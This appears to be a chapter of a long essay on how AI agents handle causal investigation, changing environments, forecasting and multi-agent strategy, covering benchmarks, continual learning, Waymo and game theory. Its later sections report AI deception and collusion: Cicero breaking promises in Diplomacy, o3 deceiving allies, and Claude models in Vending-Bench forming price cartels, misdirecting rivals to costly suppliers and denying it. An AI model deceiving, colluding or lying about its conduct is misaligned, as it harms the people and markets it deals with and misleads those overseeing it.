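*CausaLab* (2026) points out that written questions can't easily separate causal reasoning from recitation. Researchers now therefore let agents experiment on simulated systems whose causes the agents can't look up. One such test, NewtonBench, uses altered laws of physics in 324 tasks, according to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026). *SciGame* (2026) pairs real laws with altered ones to check whether an agent follows its evidence when the evidence conflicts with what it has read.

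*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on designing drones. Each model could test 200 drones in up to ten batches, but it saw the damage only on the drones that returned. In one group of scenarios, a stronger antenna gets more drones shot down, because a working antenna helps the enemy find them. It looks like an obvious improvement, though, because most of the drones that return have broken antennas.

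Designs by the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 68.0% survival rate, compared with 49.0% for the unchanged starting design and 78–85% for the best possible designs. Language models that graded the agents' reports gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions. The graders agreed only moderately on this, but the agents' actions also showed poor experimenting. In 74.4% of sessions with the antenna scenarios, the agent tried no more than two settings for at least one component. In 9.7%, it found a good antenna setting but submitted a worse one.

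The comparison with the best possible designs is somewhat harsh. By the standard from the distributor example, telling a 70% survival rate from an 80% one takes about 300 drones of each design, and the agents had 200 in total. They couldn't simply compare designs, so they needed to work out why drones were being lost. In early runs, a software leak showed some agents the scenario's name, which hinted at the trap. Survival in those runs was on average 18.5 points higher than after the researchers fixed the leak. The agents could evidently use the right explanation once they had it, but had more trouble finding it.

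*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tests how well models can identify which variables influence which. A conventional statistical method scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, just below the 23.6% for random guessing. The researchers treat these figures mainly as a check on their test, which they plan to recalibrate.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models do better. In its main test, the agent has to explain why the output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped, and find a repair that restores at least 90% of what the best repair would. It has about 25 controls and 15 experiments, each of which returns data on 400 units. Over three runs, GPT-6 Astra met both requirements in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

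The researchers could check every experiment against the hidden causes, so they could see where investigations stopped. These figures are from each model's first run:

| Share of cases in which the agent | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that affects the cause, on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% |
| Also tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% |
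| Tried a repair that works | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| Recommended a repair that works | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Also explained the cause | 41% | 43% | 17% |

The two GPT models nearly always found a control that mattered. They failed mostly because they missed the right setting or a second control that the repair also needed. When two independent causes each explained part of the loss, no model repaired more than 6% of cases. Fixing one cause brings only a partial recovery, so an agent has to realise that a disappointing result can come from a correct but incomplete fix.

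Choosing what to test was much harder than answering a question someone else had posed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored up to 90% on a companion test where the question named the comparison or decision to make, but it repaired almost none of the failing systems when it had to choose what to test. Memory also mattered, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. The standard test shows an agent only its latest result and its own notes, and giving GPT-6 Astra the full history raised its success rate from 41% to 56%.

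A very simple program found a working repair in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for the best model, GPT-6 Astra. The program ranked the controls by their correlation with output and tested the most promising ones. It was poor at explaining the cause, but that may not matter to a company that wants to recover its sales.

The test is harder than real life in one respect. Its designers assigned each control's role at random, so ordinary knowledge of greenhouses is unreliable, whereas a founder investigating why sensors fail can start with the battery and ignore the colour of the case. In most other respects the test is easier. Fifteen experiments with 400 units each give 6,000 results immediately and do no lasting damage, and the system doesn't change or react.

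### What researchers now disagree about

Pearl is still right that a system can't generally work out what an intervention would do from observation alone. But this is now a weak objection to language model agents, because they read about other people's experiments and can run their own. Cremer's interviewees were divided over whether deep learning could form explanatory models at all. It is now more useful to ask how well agents investigate, and researchers disagree about what limits them.

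*CausalGame*, by Chen and colleagues, concludes that none of the 30 models reasons reliably about causes, and that this is the main bottleneck. More reasoning effort brought no consistent gain, and a better harness raised survival without closing the gap. However, the newest models tested were older than GPT-6 Astra. The ACED results can't identify the bottleneck, because weak causal reasoning, bad statistics or a poor search through the options could each cause the same failure. Chen and colleagues recommend giving agents explicit help with choosing experiments, keeping track of evidence and combining partial solutions.

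Some of that help could come from conventional software. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) describes a system in which the language model answers only simple questions, such as whether changing one variable would affect another. A separate statistical program uses the answers to update the probability of each possible causal network. On average, this approach did 24% better than giving the model extra training. An agent that can write code could run such a program itself, so this part of the limitation may not last long.

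The shortage of experiments is harder to fix. Richens and colleagues argue that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent has to learn some of it while acting, no faster than its environment responds. Neither the founder nor an agent can test whether she should have taken the investor's money. Both would have to rely on what happened to other companies, whose founders also had their reasons for accepting or refusing investment.

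## A world that changes and resists prediction

Records of other companies also come from earlier years. If most of those founders took an investor's money when interest rates were low, their results may be a poor guide to whether to take it now. Deep learning does little to solve this problem, because most training assumes a stationary environment, one whose rules and probabilities stay the same.

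Gradient descent reduces the average error over a set of examples, and it normally gives an example from five years ago the same weight as one from last week. A low average error implies good predictions only if future examples come from the same source. Reinforcement learning relies on a similar assumption when it averages the results of many episodes. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that researchers developed and tested most of these methods in largely stationary settings, then often assumed they would work in changing ones.

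### When old data stop helping

Suppose the founder of the sensor company wants to know the current level of weekly demand. Each week's orders equal that level plus random noise with variance σ². The level moves up or down every week by a random amount with variance τ². She estimates the current level by averaging the last *n* weeks of orders.

Averaging reduces the effect of the noise to σ²/*n*. But an observation that is *k* weeks old describes a level that has since taken *k* random steps, which adds an error with variance *k*τ². Over the whole average, these errors come to about *n*τ²/3, so the expected squared error is

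$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{n\tau^2}{3}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } n = \sqrt{3}\,\frac{\sigma}{\tau}$$

With σ = 10 sensors and τ = 1, the best choice is about 17 weeks. Taking the square root of the formula gives the typical error:

| Weeks averaged | Typical error if demand never moves | Typical error if demand drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 17 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
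| 1,000 | 0.3 | 18.3 |

In the drifting market, averaging 1,000 weeks of orders is worse than using last week's orders alone, which gives a typical error of 10. Giving recent weeks more weight helps a little. If she knows σ and τ, and both kinds of variation follow bell curves, the best weighting reduces the error to about 3.1. No network, however large, can do better from these orders alone. If demand drifts three times as fast, the best window shrinks to about six weeks and the error rises to 5.9.

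Drift makes the shortage of experience worse. The founder needed about 200 weeks to detect an advertising effect of ten sensors a week, and the effect could easily change in that time. A chain with hundreds of branches can collect the same evidence in a month, before much has changed.

She can do better than the formula if she knows why demand changed. If a rival closed in March, she can immediately discard the figures from before March, while an average takes weeks to reflect the change. A language model can do this too if it has information about the closure.

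### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

An obvious remedy is to keep training the network as new data arrive. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old skills. Suppose a network learns to forecast orders from restaurants and then trains only on orders from hospitals. Its training error no longer includes restaurants, so training can favour a change in the weights that slightly improves the hospital forecasts but ruins the restaurant ones. Researchers described this problem in 1989. Common remedies are to mix old examples into the new training, penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or add new weights and leave the old ones unchanged.

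A network can also lose plasticity, meaning it gets worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired its categories to make thousands of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on one pair, tested it on new pictures from that pair, and then moved on to the next. The tasks did not get harder, and they never retested the network on old pairs, so neither difficulty nor forgetting could explain a falling score.

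The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse. An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

Dohare's team also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which OpenAI Five had also used, did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Its performance collapsed even when the friction stayed the same, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode.

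In the failing robot, most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they contributed almost nothing to its output. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that before a network fails on a new task, its error surface goes flat in most directions, which leaves gradient descent with little information about how to adjust the weights.

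Dohare and colleagues found a fairly simple fix for loss of plasticity. They repeatedly reset a tiny share of the least-used units to random values, and the network kept learning indefinitely. A penalty on large weights, like the third term in AlphaZero's formula, also helped. Loss of plasticity is therefore a weakness of standard training methods, not of neural networks in general. The experiments used small networks because running them on large language models would have cost far too much.

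Evidence about forgetting in language models is mixed. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that larger models forget more. But *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that five of six models also got better at questions about earlier events after further training on recent text. Recent web pages probably repeat a lot of older knowledge, so training on them would work much like mixing in old examples. A company that trained a model only on its own sales emails would not get that protection against forgetting.

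### A world too big for a fixed policy

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave a more general argument for continual learning, which they called the big world hypothesis. In many problems the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent can't store the right action for every situation, however long it trains. It has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on the situations it is about to face.

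Suppose an agent can remember the habits of only 50 of its 1,000 customers. Any fixed set of 50 covers 5% of them. An agent that keeps replacing old entries with the customers it is about to meet could be prepared for nearly every meeting, even if no customer ever changes. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, argue that any agent that is part of its world faces this kind of limit, whatever its capacity.

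The argument is convincing against a policy that never changes, but it doesn't show that the weights have to change. An agent that reads a customer's file before each meeting is already adapting in the way Javed and Sutton recommend.

### Weights, context and notes

Language model agents mostly adapt through their context window and their notes. The context holds exact details and takes effect immediately, so an agent can use a customer's new address in the next email. But space is limited, and old material eventually has to be removed. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had agents run a simulated software company for 500 days. They found that two existing open-source harnesses didn't manage the context reliably for that long. Their own harness deletes the history at the start of each simulated week and keeps only a file that the agent can edit.

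Notes can last for years, and a person can read and correct them, but they contain only what the agent chose to write down. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists four points where a memory can fail: the agent doesn't preserve it, can't find it later, finds it but doesn't use it, or uses it without benefit. For example, an agent could record in May that a hotel chain never pays early, yet still assume an early payment in its October budget.

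Updating a network's weights can store skills that are hard to put into words, such as noticing that a friendly reply is really a refusal. The update affects every later prediction without taking up any context. But updating usually takes many examples and can damage other skills, and there is no simple way to delete a lesson that turns out to be wrong.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrated the difference in 2025 with saxophone lessons. In his example, a teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play the piece without ever having practised. No notes would be good enough, because people learn to play the saxophone by practising.

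### Notes against weights in recent tests

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared the two directly. The researchers gave models a stream of 200 small grid puzzles based on 25 hidden rules. Each rule came back after a gap with a new puzzle, so remembering an old answer did not help. A model received one penalty point for each wrong answer and each worked example it requested, and 16 points if it failed. After the stream, the researchers stopped all learning and tested the model on new puzzles, some with the same 25 rules and some with new rules. They then compared its penalty total with that of a copy whose memory they had wiped before every puzzle.

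| Model | What it carried forward | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Notes, with expert instructions to save a tested program for each rule | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Worked examples, stored and replayed automatically | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Updated weights | 57% | 29% |

The 12% and the 7% are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.3 Flash therefore gained little or nothing from notes it wrote without instructions, but it saved a great deal once it had guidance on what to write. The models in Earthborne Rangers also did better with a strategy guide. Updating the weights was the only method that clearly helped with new rules.

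That success depended on having a stronger model as a teacher. Qwen learned by imitating GLM, which had expert guidance, in situations Qwen had reached. Lenton and colleagues also tried methods without a teacher, including reinforcement learning from Qwen's own results, but these were unsuccessful. If a founder's agent is already the best model available, there is no stronger model for it to imitate.

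*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight ways of updating one small model, Qwen3-8B, and found that the best method depends on what is changing. Rewriting the model's instructions raised its score on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all the gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. When tested on facts that had changed in Wikipedia, the same method learned the most new facts but did worse on facts that had stayed the same. Reinforcement learning handled changed facts best but was bad at predicting share prices, where the feedback is mostly noise. A method that kept the model close to its earlier version did well on share prices but damaged the model's knowledge of facts that hadn't changed.

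A company faces all these kinds of change at once. It enters new markets, its suppliers' prices change on known dates, and its customers' tastes drift slowly, with a lot of noise that makes the drift hard to detect. An agent would need to recognise each kind of change before it could choose how to learn from it.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests larger models on more realistic work. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five professional assignments, and an agent has to pass one to unlock the next. Agents can keep notes and other files, but their weights stay fixed. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Across 17 systems, giving agents feedback and a second attempt added a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

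The exam's designers see this as evidence that agents struggle to learn from experience, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish that. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete about 24% of the tasks and pass about 46% of the assignments, which is close to Opus 5's results. If the later assignments are harder, an agent could also learn a good deal while its pass rate stayed steady. Comparing each agent with a copy that starts every assignment without its notes, as in Continual-ARC, would help determine how much the agents learn.

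### Is this the main obstacle to long-term work?

In 2025, Patel thought the lack of continual learning was a huge obstacle. He argued that people are valuable employees mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A language model whose work rates 5 out of 10 on its first day will still rate about the same months later.

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) argues instead that an agent must first be able to run for a long time without forgetting, and that this depends on the harness. In its one long trial, the agent's written records carried over when the work moved to a different software framework, and only the launch scripts and an adapter had to change. By the paper's standard, a method that updates weights is an advance only if it preserves more than good records do. Results from two benchmarks give this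 view some support. In YC-Bench, another simulated company, agents that made good use of their notes tended to do better. On ARC-AGI-3, preserving a model's earlier reasoning greatly raised its score.

Continual-ARC suggests that both sides are partly right. Good notes are enough for facts and for procedures the agent will reuse, but getting better at tasks that are new each time seems to require changing the weights, at least in small models.

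The lack of continual learning is probably not the main obstacle to an agent making a company's largest decisions. The models in Earthborne Rangers tried very few kinds of deck, and an agent that never tries an alternative can't learn its value by any method. Large decisions also give an agent very few examples to learn from, while the Wikipedia experiment used 500 changed facts for each round of training. Continual learning should matter much more for frequent work, such as sales emails and customer complaints, where an agent could collect hundreds of examples in a few weeks.

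### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, shows how well learned systems can cope with a changing world and where they still fail. Driving is a series of short tasks with no long-term strategy, but it takes place in the real world among other people. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports company figures showing 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer serious crashes.

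Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025) reports that preparation included more than a year of trips for employees and their guests, staged emergencies on private tracks and thousands of simulated situations. The company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master."

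Construction zones were among the hard parts for Waymo's driverless cars. In spring 2026, the cars repeatedly drove into closed work zones. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and later resumed the service. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. California banned the driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the regulator's complaint that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. The company said the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions, according to Kelety (2026) in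 *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

The cars can have an excellent average safety record and still fail repeatedly at road closures. If closures make up one mile in 10,000, and a car is 100 times as dangerous there as elsewhere, they raise its overall risk by only about 1%. A closure can also change a familiar road overnight, so knowing the usual layout may make failure more likely. The reports don't include the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so we can't calculate how often they fail.

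Waymo could stop the service, put specialists behind the wheel and try again, but the sensor company might not get a second chance after a rare mistake, such as missing a change in food safety law.

### Barak and Edelman's argument

The research on continual learning assumes that an agent that learned better would also plan better. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman questioned how much an agent would gain from planning better. They accepted that AI would become far better than people at many kinds of work, but thought the real world was too unpredictable for this to bring a large advantage in long-term strategy. They were disputing the idea that AI systems with long-term goals would inevitably outcompete people.

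Their starting point is that uncertainty grows with distance. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule for tomorrow, but a few weeks ahead neither can do much better than the average for the season. For a numerical version, suppose a market's departure from its normal level shrinks by a tenth each month and random events add new variation. Even someone who knows this rule perfectly can explain only part of the later variation:

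| Months ahead | Share of the variation a perfect forecaster can explain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 6 | 28% |
| 12 | 8% |
| 36 | 0.05% |

Three years ahead, the best possible forecaster does hardly better than someone who always predicts the normal level. Extra intelligence therefore helps most over medium time spans, where prediction is difficult but still possible.

Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. An engineer's design can be tested before anyone builds it, but a ten-year strategy can't be tested before a company carries it out. They imagine a company with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers competing against a company run entirely by AI, and doubt that the all-AI company would have much of an advantage. They also doubt that a board would follow an AI's strategy if nobody could explain it.

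They cite test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations as evidence. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above it, although they earned only a third as much. If processing information were the key to leading a company, they argue, chief executives should come from the very top of the range.

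### Replies to the argument

The Swedish figures are weak support. Boards choose chief executives for many qualities, including experience, contacts and charm, and choosing for several qualities at once lowers the average on each. Scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest, which suggests that ability does matter. In a reply to critics, Edelman agreed that the point based on these figures "might be the weakest in the article." Differences between people also can't show what a system far outside the human range could do.

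A more serious objection is that many important quantities don't return to a normal level. Money, technology and reputation accumulate. A company that grows by 3% a month instead of 2% is 42% larger after three years, even if nobody could have predicted its growth in any particular month. Small advantages in ordinary decisions can add up to a large strategic one. Barak and Edelman could answer that these are short-term advantages, which a human chief executive with good AI tools would also have, but this is true only as long as the human's own contribution doesn't slow the company down.

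Planning also helps with events that nobody can predict. A founder who keeps six months of cash and a second supplier doesn't need to know which crisis is coming. But such precautions are simple and well known, so they leave less room for a brilliant planner than chess does.

The argument is therefore strongest against elaborate plans in which each step depends on a precise forecast of the one before, and much weaker against an agent that makes slightly better decisions every day and adjusts quickly when something changes. It is also not a reason to think AI can't reach the human level in strategy, since an unpredictable world limits people just as much.

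### How well AI systems forecast

Forecasting tests provide some direct evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, in which people and models estimate the probabilities of future events. Their Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

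In results published in October 2025, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments) scored 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Models had been improving steadily, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, give or take about a year. If the trend continued, the best models are now roughly level with the best human forecasters. In summer 2025, an AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with several hundred entrants.

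In CEO-Bench, a simulation of running a company, agents had to predict each week how much cash they would have four weeks later. Chen and colleagues compared five models, and the two that did better in the simulation had also made much more accurate forecasts in the first weeks. Accurate forecasting evidently goes with better management, at least in a simulated market, but better models are also better at many other things, so forecasting may not explain their results.

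None of this settles Barak and Edelman's argument, because they expected AI to do well at short- and medium-term forecasting. ForecastBench began in 2024, so its 2025 results covered events at most a little over a year ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting experts' political forecasts, found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. To refute the argument, models would have to forecast much better than people that far ahead, and nobody can score the five-year forecasts of today's models before 2031.

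Even with a good forecast, the founder may not know what to do. A model could correctly estimate a 30% chance that a hotel chain will change suppliers next year, yet be unable to predict whether a lower price would affect that decision.

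## Other people with their own aims

The hotel chain's purchasing manager makes that decision, and she has her own aims. She is also trying to predict the founder, who might lower the price if the chain threatens to leave. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five also faced opponents that reacted to them, but in a kind of game that has an unusual mathematical guarantee.

### Why self-play works in two-player contests

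In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side wins, the other loses. Let *u*(π, σ) be the first player's average result when she follows policy π and her opponent follows policy σ. Either policy may include random choices. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that in any finite game of this kind

$$\max_\pi \min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma) = \min_\sigma \max_\pi u(\pi,\sigma) = v$$

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee herself, even if her opponent knows her policy. The middle is the lowest result the opponent can hold her to. Because the two are equal, there is a pair of policies, which game theorists call an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. If the game favours neither side, *v* is zero, and a player with an equilibrium policy never loses on average, whoever the opponent is.

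In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy is to pick each option a third of the time. A player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 points a game to someone who always picks paper. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the system that keeps finding weaknesses like this, so training tends to remove them. A system that trained only against its latest copy could cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Methods that average over many versions avoid this.

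Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory. Dota 2 counts as such a game because OpenAI Five's five characters shared all their information and so acted as one player. In practice, training doesn't reach a perfect equilibrium, which is why a much weaker program could beat KataGo.

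The guarantee disappears with a third player, even if the total winnings stay fixed. Suppose three people divide $100 by majority vote. Any two of them can agree to split the money and leave the third with nothing, so no policy can guarantee any of them a share.

### Left or right

The guarantee also disappears when players share an interest. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to pass safely. If both keep left or both keep right, each gets 1 point. If they choose differently, they crash and each loses 10. "Everyone keeps left" is an equilibrium, and so is "everyone keeps right". As *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020) points out, neither convention is better in practice. But a driver who follows one convention crashes among drivers who follow the other. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where a player who plays her half of one equilibrium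 still gets at least *v* when her opponent plays his half of another.

Lerer and Peysakhovich produced this failure with neural networks in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018). Ten agents learned to cross a grid to their goals while seeing only the squares near them. In some training runs they all ended up driving on the left, and in others they all ended up on the right. Agents earned high rewards with the partners they had trained with, but did worse when the researchers mixed agents that drove on different sides. More self-play would not have helped, because the agents in each group already played well with each other.

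Training an agent with a few observations of the group it was about to join mostly fixed the problem. The agent was also rewarded for matching the observed actions, which steered self-play towards the group's convention. Copying those actions without self-play did not work, because there were too few observations to cover every situation.

Prices can depend on conventions too. Suppose a sensor costs the founder $60 to make and is worth $100 to the hotel chain. Any price in between leaves both better off, so a seller and a buyer trained together might settle on $95, while another pair might settle on $65. If the seller from the first pair met the buyer from the second, each might hold out for the price it was used to, and they would miss a deal that would have gained them $40 in total.

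Language models have an advantage here because human writing describes many human conventions. A model can learn from text, without self-play, that the British drive on the left and that a buyer's first offer is seldom the last. It may still have to learn how a particular hotel chain negotiates.

### Hidden cards

Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that "most real-world strategic interactions involve hidden information" and that most AI researchers had neglected it. Brown worked on two-player poker, which is zero-sum, so the guarantee still applies, but finding the equilibrium required different methods from those used in Go.

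Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player may bet another $100. Her hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless. Her opponent can fold, or pay $100 for a chance to win the $200 now in the pot. The opponent will always fold if she bets only with unbeatable hands, and will always pay if she bets with every hand. Her best policy is to bet with every unbeatable hand and half of the worthless ones, so that a third of her bets are bluffs. Paying then earns the opponent an average of ⅓ × $200 − ⅔ × $100 = $0, the same as folding.

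In poker, whether a player should bet with a worthless hand depends on how often she would have bet with a good one. In Go, a player can choose the best move in a position without considering positions that didn't arise, and AlphaZero's search relies on this. Bakhtin, Wu and their co-authors call that kind of search unsound for games with hidden information or simultaneous moves. Poker programs instead adjust the policy for all possible hands together, giving more weight to actions that would have done better in hindsight. Over many rounds of adjustment, the average policy approaches an equilibrium.

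Libratus, a program by Brown and his adviser Tuomas Sandholm, played four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em for 20 days in January 2017 and finished $1.7 million ahead. In 2019 their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker, where von Neumann's guarantee no longer holds. Self-play still worked, probably because poker gives players few chances to cooperate.

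So hidden information alone is no longer a good reason to expect AI systems to fail. But unlike a poker program, the founder can't list everything that might be hidden. The purchasing manager may have lost half her budget, received a better offer or decided to leave in June.

### Cicero in Diplomacy

Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War, combines these difficulties. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling more than half. Before each turn, they negotiate in private, then write their orders simultaneously. One player's unit can support another's, so players benefit from alliances, but no promise is binding.

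Self-play worked badly even in a version of Diplomacy without conversation. DORA, a program that learned from scratch, was superhuman in the two-player game. In the full game, it played well with copies of itself but poorly with other players.

Its successor, Diplodocus, kept self-play but stayed closer to human habits. It maximized

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \tau)$$

where τ is a policy that imitates human players, *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far π departs from it, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose people in some position attack an ally 10% of the time and support the ally 90% of the time, and attacking would earn 0.2 points more. With λ = 1, the best policy attacks 12% of the time. With λ = 0.1 it attacks 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 almost always. Diplodocus used a low λ for its own moves but expected other players to follow human habits more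 closely. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of it had the highest average scores among everyone who played more than two games.

Meta's Cicero added conversation in 2022, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*. A planner predicted each player's move from the board and the conversation so far, then chose Cicero's own. Its training again combined self-play with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. A language model with 2.7 billion weights, trained further on human games containing 12.9 million messages, then wrote messages to suit the planned moves. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor.

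Cicero entered 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero's success may have owed little to conversation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which three of the seven could send messages. The most useful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres, which could be due to chance, while starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies of Cicero already plan alike, so this test may understate the value of talking to people. But in about two dozen games with human players, Cicero won nearly every time even though it persuaded people less than other humans did, as measured by whether players changed the moves they had planned before a conversation.

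### Was Cicero honest?

Cicero's designers meant it to be largely honest, so they based each message on the move it planned to make that turn. But it revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could promise a move it planned to make, then switch to another without telling anyone. Any moves it mentioned for later turns came from a model that imitated people, not from its own planner.

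Peter Park and others argued in 2024 that Cicero had engaged in premeditated deception. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, then assured England that it would help defend the same waters. Wongkamjan and colleagues nevertheless found that Cicero deceived people less than human players did. They counted any broken promise as deception, even if the player had only changed plans.

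These findings are compatible, because a system can deceive less often than people do and still deceive them. The argument about intent also makes little practical difference to an ally such as England, who plans around a promise and loses the same territory whether it was a lie or became false ten minutes later.

More recent language models can play Diplomacy without a separate planner. In 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every had several of them play each other. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived its allies, while Anthropic's Claude models were reluctant to betray anyone. No people took part, so the games don't show whether o3 could have kept human allies' trust.

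### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has built a competition closer to the founder's situation. Its *Vending-Bench 2* describes this competition, Vending-Bench Arena, in which each model runs its own vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. As in the single-player version, each model starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, finds suppliers and negotiates with them by email. The models can also email each other, trade goods and send money. Each model's score is its own final bank balance.

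According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the models know that their rivals are AI systems, but not which model runs which machine, because they go by human pseudonyms. They can also complain to management, but they get only an automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon", as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes.

Price agreements are tempting in this setting. Suppose two machines sell water that costs them $1 a bottle, with these daily profits:

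| | Rival charges the agreed price | Rival undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **You charge the agreed price** | $20 each | You $4, rival $27 |
| **You undercut** | You $27, rival $4 | $11 each |

On any single day, undercutting earns more whatever the rival does. But over a year, a machine that breaks the agreement gains $7 on the first day and then loses $9 on every day of the price war that follows, so keeping the agreement is worthwhile unless the rival is slow to notice, easily talked into another truce, or about to leave. There is also no benefit in keeping it on the last day of the year, when nobody can retaliate. If both sides expect it to fail then, they have less reason to keep it the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day.

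In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied it, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals desperate for stock. In the five games in June, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never accepted them. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 finished last.

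The July balances below come from TechFeed and the number of broken truces from TechRepublic. The September results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which also describes Opus 5's price agreements in July.

| Round | Model | Average final balance | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 | Broke 2 truces |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games; broke 11 truces |
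| July | Kimi K3 | About $3,200 | Broke 1 truce |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | None |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | None; rejected the idea about 30 times |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | None |

*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price in July and soon sold below it.

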